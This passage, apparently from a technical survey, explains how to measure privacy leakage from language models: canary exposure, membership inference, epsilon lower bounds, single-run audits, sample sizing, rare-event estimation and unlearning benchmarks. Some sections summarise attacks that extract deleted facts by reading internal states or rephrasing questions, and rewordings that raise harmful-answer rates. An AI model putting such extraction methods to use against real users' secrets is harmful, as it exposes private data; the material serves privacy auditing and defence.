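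The figure of 0.64 is higher than an epsilon of 0.1 should allow. Swapping a random member with a random non-member changes two training records, so the member can be at most e^0.2, or about 1.22, times as likely to outscore the non-member as the reverse. That limits the AUC to about 0.55 on average. Marek and colleagues report the best result from a search over attack settings, which inflates it somewhat. They also trained the shadow model on a different part of the same data, so it may have revealed which records the target model lacked. A fault in the private training could also have raised the AUC. Until someone finds the cause, the 0.64 is poor evidence of how much the private models leaked.

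### Benchmarks that need no model

Some earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 on large language models. Hayes and colleagues consider those results unreliable because the studies treated text from before a model's training cut-off as members and later text as non-members. A guesser could do well on such a test by looking for dates or recent events, without using the model.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr reported the problem in *Blind baselines beat membership inference attacks for foundation models* (2024). A blind baseline guesses membership from the texts alone. Panda and colleagues cite the paper as one of several that found the attacks succeeded mainly because of differences between the two groups of text, not memorisation.

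Like dates, style can reveal membership. If a bank compared its customers' emails with emails its testers had written, a guesser could tell them apart by spelling alone. The most reliable remedy is to choose at random which records to include before training begins. If training is already over, testers need matched controls and a blind baseline run on the same records. An attack that does no better than the baseline does not show that the model leaks. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) proposes an audit that doesn't need random assignment, but any such method has to account for what the texts reveal by themselves.

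### From exposure to epsilon

Differential privacy limits the ratio of the two rates. If training satisfies a given epsilon, every membership test has

true positive rate / false positive rate ≤ e^ε

so a measured ratio gives a minimum for epsilon. Jagielski uses this to convert the median exposure E of a set of canaries:

1. Set the threshold at the score of the median canary. Half the canaries pass it, so the true positive rate is 0.5.
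2. An exposure of E bits means that a share 2^(−E) of the references score at least as well. That share is the false positive rate.
3. Divide and take the natural logarithm:

ε ≥ ln(0.5 / 2^(−E)) = ln 2 × (E − 1)

If the median exposure is 5 bits, the false positive rate is 1/32 and the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate is 16, so epsilon is at least 2.77. Unleaked secrets have a median exposure of 1 bit, which gives a lower bound of 0.

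Epsilon normally describes the effect of one record. If each canary appeared four times, the test has measured the effect of four records, so the minimum epsilon for one record is 2.77 / 4, or 0.69. This division can make severe leaks look mild. In the bank-query experiment, codes repeated 16 times had a median exposure of 13.29 bits, the maximum. The formula gives a minimum epsilon of 8.52 for all 16 copies but only 0.53 per copy.

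Under leak A, a threshold at the median rank gives a lower bound on epsilon of only 0.01. A threshold that flags only codes ranked first has a true positive rate of 1.01% and a false positive rate of 0.01%, so epsilon is at least ln 101, or 4.62. For this reason, Jagielski suggests reporting the lower bound at a low false positive rate when there are enough canaries.

Most practical guarantees have a second parameter, delta, which is a small allowance for the guarantee to fail. Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyGuard*, a paper on Meta's software for privacy testing, give the formula with delta included:

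ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate)

They also apply it the other way round, to the share of non-members that the test correctly clears and the share of members it misses. This matters for leak B, where no trained code ranks in the bottom half. A rank there proves that a code was not in the training data, so no finite epsilon can hold without a large delta. Yet leak B only doubles the chance that a first guess is right, so a high epsilon doesn't always mean that secrets are easy to guess.

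### Making the bound valid

The rates in these formulas come from samples, so to get a valid lower bound, the tester should use the lower confidence limit for the true positive rate and the upper limit for the false positive rate. Suppose 32 of 64 codes rank in the top 1/32 of all 10,000 candidates. The false positive rate is known exactly, because the tester drew the codes at random and scored every candidate. The true positive rate could plausibly be as low as 39%, which reduces the minimum epsilon from 2.77 to about 2.5. If the tester had only 64 references and two passed the threshold, the false positive rate could be as high as 11%, and the minimum would fall to about 1.2.

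A tester who tries many thresholds and reports the best result will overstate the leak, so it is better to fix the threshold in advance or choose it on a separate set of canaries.

A harder problem is that ordinary confidence intervals assume canaries don't affect each other. Melis and colleagues point out that training on all the canaries at once breaks this assumption. Auditors used to avoid the problem by training hundreds of models, some with a single chosen record and some without it, but this takes far too much compute for large models.

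### Auditing from a single training run

*Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) proved that one training run can be enough to audit a model. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it in the training data, trains the model once, and scores every canary. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring were not, and makes no guess about the rest.

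If training satisfies epsilon with a delta of zero, the number of correct guesses is no higher, statistically, than if each guess were an independent coin flip that comes up right with probability

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

This remains true even though the canaries were used in the same training run. The auditor looks for the largest epsilon that would make the observed number of correct guesses too unlikely. If 80 of 100 guesses are right, epsilon is at least 0.96 with 95% confidence. If all 100 are right, the lower bound is 3.49, the highest that 100 guesses can give at that confidence level. A positive delta lowers these bounds slightly.

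Steinke and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers trained with differential privacy. They saw every step of training and could insert artificial updates in place of real images. For proved epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8, their lower bounds were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 respectively. Part of the gap between the proved values and the lower bounds comes from the method. In an idealised example with a true epsilon of 4.38, the method's best lower bound was 2.675, even with 100,000 canaries.

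Later methods narrowed the gap by using more information from the scores. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) fitted bell curves to the scores of included and excluded canaries instead of reducing each score to a yes-or-no guess. For a proved epsilon of 8, their lower bound was about 6.7, compared with 3.3 in the same test for the original method and 4.7 for a method by Mahloujifar and colleagues that audits the whole trade-off between error rates. The improvement depends on the scores following bell curves and on access to every training step.

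Single-run audits can't detect every leak. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, identify three kinds that they miss or understate:

- A program exposes only a few records. Their example publishes one record, chosen at random.
- A program leaks only on rare occasions, and the audited run is probably not one of them.
- A program mixes records so thoroughly that nobody can work out one without knowing the others.

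The first is a problem for anyone looking for leak A. Suppose an auditor includes 500 codes and five are fully exposed. Five correct guesses out of five prove only that epsilon is at least 0.2, because five lucky guesses in a row are not very unusual. The ranks are much stronger evidence, since an average of only 0.05 codes out of 500 would rank first by chance. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes a 2024 variant that is closer to ranking, in which the auditor guesses which of several canaries went into training.

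### Audits of language models

Panda and colleagues used the single-run method to audit a language model with access only to the final model's token scores. They describe this as the first audit of a language model to give a useful bound under realistic conditions. They made 1,000 canaries, inserted about half of them at random, and fine-tuned GPT-2 with a proven epsilon of 4. With canaries that ended in a new token, the best of four setups gave a lower bound on epsilon of 1.24 at 95% confidence and 1.01 at 99%. Canaries with random tokens gave bounds of 0.13 and 0 at the same confidence levels. Larger GPT-2 models gave bounds of up to 1.29.

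These results depended on favorable conditions. Each canary appeared about 100 times in training. Ten appearances were enough for a lower bound of 0.91, but with about one appearance the bound was 0. It was also 0 when the models learned to predict the whole text of each canary, because the scores for the text outside the secret added noise. The bound was 0.84 when random tokens came before the secret and 0.63 when ordinary text did.

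A lower bound of 1.24 is compatible with the proved upper bound of 4, and the true epsilon need not be close to 1.24. The highest result the audit could have given, with 100 guesses at 99% confidence, was 2.99. A developer without a proof can't treat an audit result as a guarantee.

### What a proved epsilon means for guessing

A proof gives an upper limit on guessing. Suppose a single email contains the code 7302. A model trained without that email can't help an attacker, whose first guess is right with probability 1/10,000. Adding the email to the training data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from delta, and "the first guess is right" is one such outcome. More generally, for B guesses at one of N equally likely codes,

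chance of success ≤ e^ε × B/N + δ

The table leaves out delta, which is usually tiny compared with these figures.

| Proved epsilon | 1 guess | 10 guesses | 100 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.011% | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.027% | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 0.55% | 5.5% | 55% |
| 8 | 30% | almost no limit | almost no limit |

Each unit of epsilon allows up to 1.44 bits of min-entropy leakage. An epsilon of 8 is common in research, but it allows up to 11.5 of the code's 13.29 bits to leak.

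Steinke and colleagues prove a related result for an attacker who starts with a probability p that a statement is true. If epsilon limits the effect of swapping the true value for another, then, apart from delta, the attacker's probability after seeing the model is at most

p / (p + (1 − p) × e^(−ε))

For the four-digit code and an epsilon of 8, this gives 23%. Many guarantees cover adding or removing a record rather than swapping one. A swap counts as two such changes, so epsilon must be doubled in this formula for those guarantees. Jagielski notes that a result in Balle, Cherubin and Hayes's 2022 work on reconstructing training data also implies the link between exposure and epsilon.

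The starting probability matters as much as epsilon. If an attacker thinks there is a 3.7% chance that somebody's PIN is 1234, an epsilon of 1 allows that first guess to succeed up to 10% of the time. For very long secrets, delta sets the limit. With an epsilon of 8 and a delta of zero, an attacker's first guess at a random code with 2⁴³ possible values could succeed with a probability of at most about one in three billion. But if delta is 1 in 100,000, the guarantee can't rule out a success probability of 1 in 100,000.

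These are worst-case limits, and actual leakage can be much lower. In the private models that Marek and colleagues trained with an epsilon of 0.1, canaries had an exposure of about 1.44 bits, which is the mean for secrets that haven't leaked.

### Detectable records and hidden secrets

A membership test can succeed on a record whose secret is still hard to guess. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 records that LiRA rated most likely to be members, 713 of which were. They calculated how hard it would be to make the model produce the next 50 tokens of each record from its first 50. Even for the easiest member, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. They found no correlation between how detectable a record was and how easily an attacker could extract it.

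This can happen because a membership score adds up small effects across a whole record. Suppose training makes each token of a 200-token email 5% more probable. The whole email becomes about 17,000 times as probable, which is easy to detect, but a four-digit code in it, at one token per digit, becomes only 1.22 times as probable. The probabilities the model already assigned to different codes may vary by more than that, so the code might rise only slightly in the ranking of guesses. To learn about the code, the tester has to score it alone and compare it with other codes substituted into the same email.

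A secret can also leak when no individual record is detectable. If an office door code appears in 50 emails, removing one of them barely changes the model, so a membership test on that email may find nothing even when the model ranks the code first among all candidates. A differential privacy guarantee for single emails gives the code little protection. An epsilon of 0.2 per email only guarantees an epsilon of 10 for all 50 together, which is high enough to allow an attacker to guess the code on the first try.

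## Deciding how many secrets and comparisons a test needs

A test that finds no leak is reassuring only if it would probably have found one. A test's power is the chance that it detects a leak of a given size, and testers can calculate it before they train anything. They also choose an acceptable chance of a false alarm, which is reporting a leak where there is none. Except where noted, the calculations below use the usual choices of 80% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

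### Exposure when nothing has leaked

A randomly drawn code that the model knows nothing about is equally likely to have any rank, so its rank divided by N, the number of candidates, is roughly uniform between 0 and 1. Its exposure exceeds t bits when that fraction is below 2^(−t), which gives

Pr(exposure > t) = 2^(−t)

An unleaked code therefore scores above 10 bits about one time in a thousand. Its score follows an exponential distribution, so the standard deviation equals the mean, which Jagielski calculated to be 1.44 bits.

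The total exposure of m independently drawn codes then follows a gamma distribution with shape m and scale 1.44. The tester reports a leak if chance alone would produce a total that high less than 5% of the time. With 64 codes, the cut-off is a mean exposure of 1.75 bits. For short candidate lists the exponential distribution is only approximate, so it is safer to estimate the cut-off by repeatedly drawing m random ranks and computing their total exposure.

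### Sizing a test of the mean

The mean of m unleaked exposures has a standard deviation of 1.44/√m. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, the cut-off has to be 1.645 standard deviations above 1.44 bits. For 80% power, the mean under the leak has to be another 0.842 standard deviations above the cut-off. If the leak adds d bits to every code's exposure,

d = (1.645 + 0.842) × 1.44 / √m

m ≈ 12.9 / d²

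A shift of 0.1 bits saves an attacker only 7% of the guesses, and detecting it takes about 1,300 codes. Detecting a leak half as large takes four times as many. For small samples, the formula gives slightly too few codes because the gamma distribution is skewed. For a shift of 1 bit, it gives 13 codes, while the exact answer is 15.

With 64 codes, the smallest shift the test would reliably detect is just under half a bit. The bank in the earlier example planted 64 codes and found a median of 1.0 bits. The same limit applies to its test, because the median of unleaked exposures varies about as much as the mean. The bank could easily have missed a leak that saves attackers a quarter of their guesses.

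These numbers apply to one model compared with a known baseline. If a tester compares two models, such as one trained with a defence and one without, both means have sampling error, so each model needs about twice as many codes, or 2,600 to detect a difference of 0.1 bits.

### A leak confined to a few secrets

The calculation changes if the leak is concentrated, as in leak A, which fully exposes 1% of the codes. Each exposed code scores about 11.8 bits more than an average unleaked one, but so few are exposed that the mean rises by only 0.12 bits. The spread also increases, from 1.44 to 1.86 bits. Detecting this leak takes roughly 1,100 codes with a test of the mean and about 60,000 with a test of the median, because the median rises by only 0.015 bits.

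It is much more efficient to ask whether any code ranks first. With 300 codes, this happens by chance 3% of the time:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^300 ≈ 0.03

Under leak A, each code has about a 1.01% chance of ranking first, so at least one of the 300 codes ranks first 95% of the time. For 80% power, 160 codes are enough. Above 512 codes, the tester has to require two first places, because chance alone would produce at least one first place more than 5% of the time.

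The same test would detect leak B, in which every code's rank is random within the top half, only 6% of the time with 300 codes. A test based on the mean would detect it with 15 codes. Checking whether every code ranks in the top half takes only five codes, because five unleaked codes all rank there about 3% of the time, while codes under leak B always do.

The right test therefore depends on the kind of leak the tester suspects. The tester has to choose it before seeing the ranks, because someone who looks first can nearly always find something unusual, such as a cluster near the top or too few codes near the bottom. A tester who suspects both kinds of leak can plan two tests and allow each a 2.5% chance of a false alarm. With 250 codes, the search for a first place would have 92% power against leak A, and the test of the mean would have 80% power against a general shift of 0.26 bits.

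### The smallest rates a sample can show

When a tester can't score every possible value, the number of matched controls limits how strong the evidence can be. Suppose a tester selects N controls and one extra record in the same way, and the model saw none of them. Each of the N + 1 records is equally likely to score highest, so the extra record outscores all the controls with probability 1/(N + 1). Cooper and colleagues use this argument in their conformal test, which sets its threshold from the controls' scores. The argument implies that N controls can't certify a false positive rate below 1/(N + 1). A rate of 1% takes at least 99 controls, and 0.1% takes at least 999.

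Even then, the certified rate is an average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. Cooper and colleagues used 5,000 Wikipedia passages as controls and set the threshold at the fifth-highest score, which certifies a false positive rate of 0.1%. The true rate for such a threshold is between 0.032% and 0.205% for 95% of possible sets of controls, and it is above the certified rate for 44% of all possible sets. The relative spread shrinks with the square root of the number of controls at or above the threshold, so a threshold at the hundredth-highest score is much more dependable than one at the fifth-highest. However, certifying a rate of 0.1% with the hundredth-highest score takes 100,000 controls.

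A similar limit applies when a test finds nothing. If a share p of secrets is fully exposed, n secrets include no exposed ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If none of 300 codes ranks first, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of codes are fully exposed. With 64 codes, the limit is 4.6%. The same rule applies to repeated sampling. If a code doesn't appear in 1,000 attempts, the model could still have a 0.3% chance of generating it on each attempt, which is 30 times the chance of a blind guess.

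When some secrets do leak, a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of plausible rates. If the true rate were at the lower end, a count at least as high as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, a count at least as low would occur 2.5% of the time. If three of 300 codes rank first, the interval runs from 0.2% to 2.9%. If ten of 1,000 do, the observed rate is the same but the interval narrows to 0.5% to 1.8%. For a count of zero, the upper end is about 3.7/n, which is higher than 3/n because the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on that side instead of 5%.

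To measure a whole guess-number curve, testers can use a result that Liu and colleagues proved for passwords. For any given number of guesses, the probability that the share recovered in a sample of m secrets exceeds the true share by more than ε is at most exp(−2mε²). The same bound applies to the probability that it falls short by more than ε. Counting errors in both directions, about 740 secrets are enough to put the measured share within five percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence. A standard inequality for cumulative curves extends this guarantee to every number of guesses at once. Five points is too coarse for the first few guesses, where leak A adds only one point, so a Clopper–Pearson interval is better there. Neither calculation includes the error in estimating each secret's guess number.

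### Many secrets, prompts and metrics

A tester who tries five prompts with each of four metrics runs 20 tests. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among the tests, allowing each 0.25%. It is valid even if the tests are related, and a test of the mean then needs only about twice as many secrets.

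An attacker will use whichever prompt works best, so a tester might rank each code under five prompts and keep the best rank. If the five rankings are unrelated, an unleaked code then has a mean exposure of 3.3 bits instead of the usual 1.44, which would look like a substantial leak. To correct for this, the tester should also keep each reference's best score or rank across the five prompts before comparing the references with the codes.

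Showing that a particular secret has leaked takes stronger evidence than showing that some secrets have. Suppose a bank issued 100 random codes to customers and wants to know which of them the model learned. With the Bonferroni correction, a code has to rank in the top five of 10,000, an exposure of about 11 bits. If the bank ranked each code against only 63 others, a code would come first by chance 1.6% of the time, so a first-place rank would be too weak to identify a leaked code if the bank checked more than three.

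Cooper and colleagues point out that their guarantee covers each candidate separately. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a test of 5,000 passages that the model never saw would wrongly flag about five. Testers who can accept a few mistakes may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged secrets that have not leaked. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the m secrets by the probability of their ranks arising by chance, from lowest to highest. It finds the largest k for which the k-th probability is at most 0.05 × k/m, then flags the first k secrets.

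### Secrets that share a training run

Jagielski, like Melis and colleagues, cautions that the scores of canaries in one model may not be independent. This doesn't cause extra false alarms if the tester drew the codes independently and scored every candidate, because the codes' ranks are then independent in a model that has learned nothing about them. But if the tester ranks all the codes against one small sample of references, an unusual sample can shift every rank in the same direction.

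Dependence between canaries matters more once codes leak. Canaries in the same run share starting weights, order of training data and learning rate. In the bank-query experiment, the median exposures of the three runs had a standard deviation of about 1 bit. Their average was 3.8 bits, and treating them as a random sample gives a 95% interval from 1.2 to 6.3 bits. Planting a million codes in each run would hardly narrow that interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between runs.

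Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If ρ is the correlation between two secrets in the same run, m secrets carry as much information about the average over runs as

m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.05, a thousand secrets are worth about 20, and no number of secrets in one run can be worth more than 20.

A company can get a better estimate of how much one model leaks by planting more secrets in that model's training data. To predict how much the same training method will leak next time, it needs more training runs.

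Side-channel attacks are easy to repeat, so research on them can show how much results vary. In *Characterisation and Estimation of the Key Rank Distribution*, Martin, Mather and colleagues simulated the same attack on a 128-bit key 1,000 times for each number of power measurements, with a new key and new noise each time. The gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the key's rank was as large as 40 bits, a factor of about a trillion. The rank varied most when it was typically between 2⁴⁰ and 2⁸⁰, a range that includes the limit of what a determined attacker can search. It varied little when attacks nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. Errors in estimating the rank averaged less than a thousandth of a bit, too small to explain the variation.

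They found the same thing in about a million measurements from a real device, which they divided into separate attacks. With about 45,000 measurements each, one attack recovered the key, while others left it ranked as low as about 2²⁰ among the possible keys. In their simulations, 25 repeats gave stable estimates of the median and the percentiles for keys that were feasible to guess, and the estimates had converged by 100 repeats.

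Training runs are only loosely comparable to side-channel attacks. Each attack has fresh measurement noise, while the differences between training runs have other causes and may be much smaller. Few developers could afford 25 training runs of a large model. Still, the results are a good reason to report every run separately and to be suspicious of a low score from a single run. Martin and colleagues also recommend percentiles because percentiles are easy to turn into a statement of risk. In their real-device data, the 10th percentile with about 23,000 measurements was 2⁴⁴, so one attacker in ten with that many measurements would find the key within 2⁴⁴ guesses.

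### Predicting leakage beyond the tested budget

A tester who can score every candidate has the whole guess-number curve and does not need to extrapolate. Repeated sampling doesn't require extrapolation either if the tester can calculate a secret's generation probability from token scores, because the formula given earlier then covers any number of attempts. Extrapolation becomes a problem when the tester can only sample text, or when a secret has too many possible wordings to score.

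Suppose a tester makes one attempt at each of many secrets and recovers 1% of them. Perhaps every secret has a generation probability of 1%, in which case 100 attempts per secret would recover about 63%. Or perhaps the model always produces 1% of the secrets and never produces the rest, in which case 100 attempts per secret would still recover 1%. A second attempt at each secret would distinguish these cases, but testing more secrets once each would not.

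Singh and Singh (2026) prove a general version of this in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. However many secrets the tester uses, the results of n attempts per secret don't in general determine the share recovered after more than n attempts. Singh and Singh illustrate this with public data on models that attempted mathematics and programming problems 10,000 times each. In four sets of results, 16 attempts per problem left the failure rate at 1,000 attempts uncertain by factors of 1.5 to over 2,600. The uncertainty comes largely from problems with a success probability between about 1/1,000 and 1/16, which models seldom solve in 16 attempts but often solve in 1,000.

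They also give a simple bound. Let a and b be the ends of a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of secrets still unrecovered after n attempts each. After any larger number of attempts k, the unrecovered share is between a^(k/n) and b. For example, if 100 attempts at each of 1,000 secrets recover 20 of them, the interval for the unrecovered share is 96.9% to 98.8%. After 10,000 attempts each, the share recovered could then be anywhere from 1.2% to 96%.

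A narrower forecast needs an assumption about how generation probabilities vary between secrets. Researchers often fit a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can mislead. If the failure rate after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.01/k^0.1, the first term dominates for the first ten attempts, and a line fitted to those points predicts a failure rate of about 0.1% after 1,000 attempts. The true rate is 0.6%, because the second term dominates by then.

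Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the counts of successes. They also devote more of their attempts to the hardest problems. Their forecasts came closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts. But Singh and Singh found that the same kind of fit understated the remaining failures on one set of mathematics problems by a factor of at least 85. They add that concentrating on hard problems helps but can't by itself determine what happens with many more attempts.

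Other methods make rare outputs easier to measure, so testers have less to extrapolate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sample from an altered model that produces the target behaviour more often, then weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than ordinary sampling needed. The method requires access to the model's weights.

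In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but repeatedly shift sampling effort toward partial outputs that seem likely to lead to the target. Another approach divides a rare event into stages. If each of six stages has a one-in-ten chance of following from the previous one, the whole event has a one-in-a-million chance, but each stage is common enough to measure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes such a method. The paper also reports that an earlier method mainly overestimates the probability of rare events, because it removes the correlations between a model's internal activations but can't make them independent.

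These estimates apply only to the prompts tested. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the target models' safeguards. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the probability for Llama 3.1 8B rose from about one in seven million to one in 700. So a secret that almost never appears in response to one prompt may appear much more often in response to another.

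In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict the worst result among many prompts from a test of a few. Suppose one prompt in 100 produces the target output with a probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 with a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4 in size. They assume it keeps shrinking by the same factor with each tenfold increase in prompts, so one prompt in 10,000 would have a probability of at least about one in 460, and one in 100,000 at least about one in 60. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

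Forecasts of misuse that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test.

A tester could use the same calculation on 1,000 canaries to predict how exposed the most exposed of 100,000 customers' codes would be. But Jones and colleagues assume that the later queries come from the same source as the tested ones, and they did not study cases where the sources differ. If every canary appears four times in the training data and one customer's code appears 50 times, a tester can't predict that customer's risk from the trend among the canaries.

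### Sample sizes for common tests

The table assumes randomly drawn secrets with 10,000 candidates each, except in the rows on controls and training runs. Tests for a leak have 80% power and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm unless the table gives other figures.

| Aim | Method | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a shift of 0.1 bits in every secret's exposure | Mean exposure | 1,300 secrets |
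| Detect a shift of 0.5 bits | Mean exposure | 55 secrets |
| Detect a difference of 0.5 bits between two models near chance level | Difference in mean exposure | About 100 secrets in each |
| Detect leak A | Median exposure | 60,000 secrets |
| Detect leak A | Mean exposure | 1,100 secrets |
| Detect leak A | Any secret ranks first | 160 secrets, or 300 for 95% power |
| Detect leak B | Mean exposure | 15 secrets |
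| Detect leak B | Every secret ranks in the top half | 5 secrets |
| Show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of secrets are fully exposed | No secret ranks first | 300 secrets |
| Show the same for 0.1% | No secret ranks first | 3,000 secrets |
| Measure the guess-number curve to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence | Share recovered at each number of guesses | 740 secrets |
| Certify an average false positive rate of 1% | Record must beat every control | 99 controls |
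| Certify an average false positive rate of 0.1% | Record must beat every control | 999 controls |
| Estimate a training method's average leakage to within 1 bit, if runs have a standard deviation of 1 bit | 95% interval across runs | 7 training runs |

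## Measuring what remains of hazardous or deleted facts

Leakage of facts is hard to measure because facts rarely come with a list of candidates to rank. Developers care about this leakage after unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds chosen information, such as personal details that someone has asked to have removed. They also care about it when a model may have picked up hazardous knowledge from ordinary text.

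### Why facts are harder to rank than codes

Unlearning researchers often use TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, who was born in Kuwait City. They train a model on the whole set, try to remove what it learned about some of the authors, and check what is left.

As with any fact in free text, the rank of that birthplace depends on the wrong answers and wording the tester chooses. A guesser who has never heard of this author could also use related knowledge to infer the birthplace from the surname. A correct guess at a fact is therefore weaker evidence of a leak than a correct guess at a random code, which offers no such clue.

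Partial answers are also hard to score. "Somewhere in Kuwait" helps a person trying to trace the author but not one who needs the exact answer to a security question. The tester has to decide how much each partial answer counts, and the measured leakage depends on that decision.

### Multiple choice, fill-in-the-blank and free answers

The simplest approach is to give the model a set of candidate answers. WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark) tests hazardous knowledge this way, with four-option questions. *ICCU* (2026) counts 1,273 of them on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. In a fill-in-the-blank test, the model sees only the question, and the tester compares the probabilities the model gives to several possible answers. In a free-answer test, the model writes its own answer without any candidates, and a person or another model judges it.

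Scores from these formats are comparable only if the tester fixes the number of guesses and allows for blind luck:

| Format | Blind success, one guess | Blind success, four guesses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 25% | 100% | The options contain clues |
| Fill-in-the-blank, 100 candidates | 1% | 4% | The rank depends on the wrong answers chosen |
| Free answer | Near 0 if the fact is hard to guess | Near 0 | The judge makes mistakes |

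Clues in the answer options can affect a multiple-choice score more than the knowledge being tested. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. They made a subset of 868 questions by dropping those that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a fill-in-the-blank set of 1,076 questions, scoring each answer separately and correcting for its length. Training models on deliberately false biology documents often raised their scores, perhaps because the models had learned how such questions work.

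Multiple choice can also understate how much knowledge a model retains. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, point out that a model may pick the wrong option and then include the hazardous knowledge in its explanation. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tried to recover deleted facts with eight prompt styles, and multiple choice recovered the least for each of the four unlearning methods they attacked.

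### What a score of 28% can mean

Suppose a model scores 28% on four-option questions for which chance really is 25%. It may know 4% of the facts completely and guess the rest:

0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.25 = 0.28

The model may know a few of the answers fully, which resembles leak A, where a few codes are fully exposed. Or it may know none of them but lean slightly towards the right answer on every question, which resembles leak B, where every code becomes a little easier to guess.

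With the usual 80% power and 5% chance of a false alarm, a test needs about 1,300 questions to detect a three-point gap. WMDP has barely enough biology questions for this. Its 408 chemistry questions could reliably detect only gaps of about 5.4 points or more.

Asking more questions of the same kind would confirm the gap but not explain it. Letting the model guess twice would hardly help either. It would find the right answer 52% of the time in the first case and, if its scores follow bell curves, about 54% of the time in the second. Telling these rates apart would take about 5,000 questions.

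A longer list of candidates separates the two cases much better. If the tester ranks each true answer among 100 candidates, about 5% of the true answers rank top in the first case, because the model retains 4% of them and a few others rank top by chance. In the second case, under the same bell-curve assumption, only 1.3% rank top. With 200 questions, that is about ten answers against three. Free answers separate the cases even more clearly, because a model that leans only slightly towards the right answer almost never produces it without seeing it listed.

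### Counting a fact as leaked within a budget of guesses

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted from LLMs?*, were early to allow several guesses in a test of deletion. They counted a deleted fact as leaked if the answer appeared anywhere among B candidates that an attacker had extracted from the model. They gave three reasons for using such a budget:

- The attacker may be able to check B answers, as with password attempts.
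- The attacker may act on all of them at once, for example by harassing someone through several possible email addresses.
- A person who asked a company to delete their work address would hardly be satisfied if some method reliably listed it among B possibilities.

Researchers deleted single facts from GPT-J, an open model from 2021, by editing a small part of its weights. With a budget of 20 guesses per fact, an attacker who could read the model's internal states recovered 38% of the facts, because the middle layers often contained the answer even when it no longer appeared in the output. An attacker who could only rephrase the question and sample answers recovered 29%. The best defence reduced the first attacker's recovery rate to 2.4% but left the second's at 28%.

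All the answers were single tokens, and some were easy to guess, such as the country where the Autonomous University of Madrid is located. A list of twenty plausible answers would include Spain even if the deletion had worked, so part of the 29% may come from ordinary guessing.

### Leak@k

Reisizadeh and colleagues use repeated samples as the guesses. They score each answer from 0, if it reveals nothing, to 1, if it reveals the whole fact. For k answers to the same question, with scores S₁ to S_k,

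leak@k = expected value of the highest score among S₁, S₂, …, S_k

When the score can only be 0 or 1, this is the chance that at least one of k answers reveals the fact. The calculation is the same as for (n, p)-discoverable extraction, except that answers are judged by meaning instead of by exact match.

To estimate it, they draw n answers, where n is larger than k, and count the number c that leak. They then work out what share of all possible sets of k answers contains at least one leaking answer:

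estimate = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two of 200 answers leak, the estimated chance of at least one leak is 1% for one attempt and 54% for 64 attempts. This estimate varies less than one based on a single batch of 64 answers, because it uses all 200. For graded scores, the estimate is the average of the formula's results at every threshold between 0 and 1.

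The table shows some of their results on TOFU for a one-billion-parameter model. A separate model judged whether each answer implied the true one. "Retrained" is a model trained from the same starting point without the facts to be forgotten. NPO is an unlearning method that trains a model to make the unwanted answers less likely, and BLUR-NPO is a variant. RULE-GradDiff is their method, which repeatedly samples from the model during unlearning and trains it against whatever leaks.

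| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Retrained | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
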